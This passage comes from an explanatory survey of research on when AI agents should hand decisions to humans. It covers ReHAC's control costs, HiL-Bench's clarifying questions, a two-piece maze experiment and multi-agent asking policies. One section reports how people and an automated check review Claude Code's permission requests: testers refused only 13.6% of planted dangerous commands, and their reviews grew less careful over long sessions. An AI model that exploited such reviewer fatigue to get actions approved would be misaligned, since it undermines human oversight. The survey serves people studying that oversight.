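where *T* measures how well the final answer matches the right one, *C* is the number of steps the human takes, and λ is the control cost of each. The researchers tried values of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. With *T* on a scale from 0 to 100, these are charges of 6, 8 and 10 points per human step. As the charge rose, the human took a smaller share of the steps and the answers got worse.

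Some of the humans were real. The researchers paid 14 graduate students to record about 2,000 attempts at questions from one dataset, HotpotQA, and also tested the policy with people on that dataset. But the students could look at GPT-4's answers while they recorded the training data. In the other experiments, GPT-4 stood in for the human altogether. Its results on 100 HotpotQA questions, with a charge of 8 points, were:

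| Who acts | Human share of steps | Task score | Score after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Simulated human alone | 100% | 54.8 | 23.9 |
| Coin toss at each step | 51% | 42.7 | 27.3 |
| ReHAC | 51% | 46.9 | 31.4 |

Before the score included a penalty for human steps, the simulated human alone gave the best answers, as it did on the other two datasets. With the penalty, ReHAC beat both the human alone and the agent alone, but so did a coin toss, so beating them is a weak test of a triage policy. Comparing ReHAC with the coin toss is more informative, because the human took half of the steps under both. ReHAC scored about 4 points higher because it chose better which steps to give the human.

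The simulated human took about 3.9 steps per question when working alone, while ReHAC used about 1.9 human steps. If the charge were below about 4 points per human step, the simulated human alone would have outscored this policy, though training with a lower charge would have produced a policy that used the human more.

Feng and colleagues assumed that humans outperform agents, and noted that this might change. Their agent is now several generations old, and researchers have since mostly studied how well agents judge when they need a person.

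### Charging only for useless questions

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a database task might ask for "quick" pit stops without defining quick. The agent keeps control but can ask questions of a simulated human, a program that answers only if the question targets one of the missing facts. The agent can notice most of the gaps only after it has started work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps with full access, but only 11% when it could read the task description and not explore the database.

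Opus 4.6 solved 91% of database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the facts, but 39% when it had to ask for them. On programming tasks, the rate fell from 69% to 9%. The other models tested, from OpenAI and Google, showed similar drops. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

The drops look large partly because an agent fails a task if it misses even one gap. An agent that finds each gap 61% of the time will find all four in a typical task about 14% of the time. In three independent attempts, it will find all four at least once about 36% of the time, close to Opus 4.6's 39%.

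Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions by precision, the share that target a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so an agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are useful, scores only 14.5%. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had nearly the same precision, 54% and 55%, but GPT-5.3-Codex had a recall of only 14%, so it rarely noticed that anything was missing.

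The researchers then trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. ReHAC, by contrast, penalizes every human step. Without the final reward, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. With the final reward and four gaps, the threshold falls to about 15%. The model became better at asking questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

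Useful questions take up a real person's time too, so a designer who cared about that would need to penalize every question. The simulated human also answers instantly and is never wrong.

### A maze with two pieces

In these tests, either the human was assumed to be better or the agent could not succeed without help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, varied which party had the advantage. A language model and a person each have a piece in the same small maze, and the team wins when either piece reaches the exit. Only one piece moves per turn. On each turn, the model can move its own piece or hand the move to the person, with or without recommending a direction. The person may ignore the recommendation.

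The starting positions determine who has the shorter route. Either the model's piece is five moves from the exit and the person's is seven, or the reverse, or both are five moves away. The prompt gives the model the map and both positions, but not the distances.

The researchers first had each model solve 50 mazes alone, with ten turns for a five-move route. Then four people played 120 games each, for 480 in total, or 40 for each combination of model and starting advantage. The table shows how often the model involved the person in its first decision:

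| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model's route shorter | Equal routes | Person's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three models that could solve the maze alone nearly always moved their own piece unless the person's was closer. Command R, released in 2024, involved the person in 42.5% of games when the person was closer and in an average of 42.5% when the person was not. Over whole games, it asked the person to move on 60% to 65% of turns, whoever was closer at the time.

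A wrong first choice did little harm. Qwen moved its own piece first in 7 of the 40 games where the person was closer. If it lost one turn in each of those games and then switched to the person's piece, the average game would take 5.18 turns, which matches the average Li and colleagues report. Qwen would have needed at least seven turns to finish alone from that position, so the pair did better than Qwen could have. The experiment included no games with the person playing alone, so we can't tell whether the pair also did better than the person would have.

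Command A+ chose the right piece nearly as often, but its choices improved the results less. When the person was closer, the team failed to finish in 12.5% of games. Only 82% of the directions it proposed led towards the exit, compared with 97% when it played alone. Working out a route from someone else's position may be harder for it.

No model handed over a move without a recommendation in its first decision. The rules make advice sensible, because the model sees the whole maze, the person sees only the area around their own piece, and a recommendation carries no penalty. Giving advice therefore isn't necessarily a sign of reluctance to give up authority. The person's piece is in a better place, but the person knows nothing that the model doesn't. Testing whether models give up decisions when they should would require people who have knowledge the model lacks.

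### Why the rate of involvement says little

The three starting conditions were equally common, so Command R involved the person in 42.5% of first decisions overall and GPT 5.6 Sol in 27.5%. These rates alone don't show which agent is more cooperative, because they ignore which piece was closer. In the games where one piece was closer, GPT 5.6 Sol chose it 91% of the time and Command R 56%. A program that involved the person at random in 27.5% of games would match GPT 5.6 Sol's rate but choose the closer piece only half the time.

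The rate also depends on which situations arise. If the person's piece had been closer in every game, GPT 5.6 Sol's rate would have been 82.5% with the same policy. To judge a triage policy, we need to know how well each party would have done in each situation, which is why Li and colleagues measured the models alone and fixed the starting distances.

Accuracy can also be misleading when the person is seldom needed. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using a web agent for 400 tasks, then trained models to predict the steps at which people would intervene. People intervened at about 15% of the test steps, so a program that never asks is right 85.3% of the time, although it misses every intervention. The best trained model had the same accuracy. It detected some interventions, but its F1 score was only 0.30, compared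 with 0.26 for a program that asks at every step.

When Guo and colleagues added such a model to the web agent, 16 users rated it 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the earlier version. The researchers didn't assign people to the two versions at random, and 12 of the 16 had never used the earlier one, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

The maze experiment also has limits. The four players helped write the paper and had only a few turns at stake. With so few players, the uncertainty is large, and Command R may be somewhat more selective than it appears. Command R also differs from the other models in more than maze-solving ability. For example, it ran without reasoning before answering, while GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen reasoned at a medium setting. A comparison of four models can't show that greater ability causes better allocation.

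Human and machine moves also counted equally, as one turn each, and switching carried no penalty. Adding a control cost for the human could change the right answers. When the person is closer, the choice is between five human moves and seven machine moves. If a human move cost more than 1.4 times as much as a machine move, the model should make every move itself, and involving the person in 82.5% of those games would be a mistake.

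### How often people step in with deployed agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to examine how people supervise it outside experiments. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn this off. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one prompt), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

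Studies disagree on whether the agent or the person stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that people interrupted more often, using logs that open-source programmers agreed to share. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and people interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. These programmers were early adopters working on public projects, and the two studies may also count questions differently.

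People more often objected after the agent finished. In the shared logs, they interrupted, corrected or rejected the work, or reported a failure, in 50.2% of prompts. This may mean the agent asks too rarely, though correcting a finished draft can take less effort than answering questions in advance.

Approval rates have the same ambiguity as involvement rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to act. They could be reviewing the requests carefully and finding nearly all the actions safe, or they could be clicking without reading. Users approve plans less readily, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents.

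An experiment helped separate the two explanations. During a programming session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request that the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught 6 that the check missed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943.

The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each request for approval therefore seems to make the next review less careful, in addition to taking time, and a constant control cost doesn't account for this effect.

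Anthropic made the automated check the default on several of its plans in August 2026. The check blocks actions that look risky, and the agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve individual actions. This triage policy reserves the user's attention for cases where the agent is stuck.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own code. The results also don't include how many safe commands the check blocked, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

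### Several agents and one person

People now often run several agents at once, so a question from one can delay an answer to another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this with separate costs for notifying the person, for the time they spend answering, and for each period a task remains unfinished. An agent that lacks a fact can ask for it, search old records at a further cost, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

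Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If *p* is the chance that the records contain the fact, and α is the chance that one search finds it if they do, the chance of success after *k* failures is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. As the chance falls, asking eventually becomes the better choice.

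An agent may be right to ask sooner if it has other work to do. Suppose it has three periods of other work and the person takes three periods to reply. If it asks first, it can work while it waits and lose no time. If it asks only after finishing the work, the task takes three periods longer. The agent can also keep searching after it has asked and withdraw the question if it finds the answer, so that only the charge for the notification applies.

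As in the medical queue, the right decision for one case depends on the other cases waiting. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that treats each task separately is always optimal. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 invented cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than with three common rules for when to ask.

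The model assumes that the person's answers are always right, and it penalizes the fiftieth notification no more than the first. If people answer questions the way they review commands, their answers would also become less reliable over a long series of questions.
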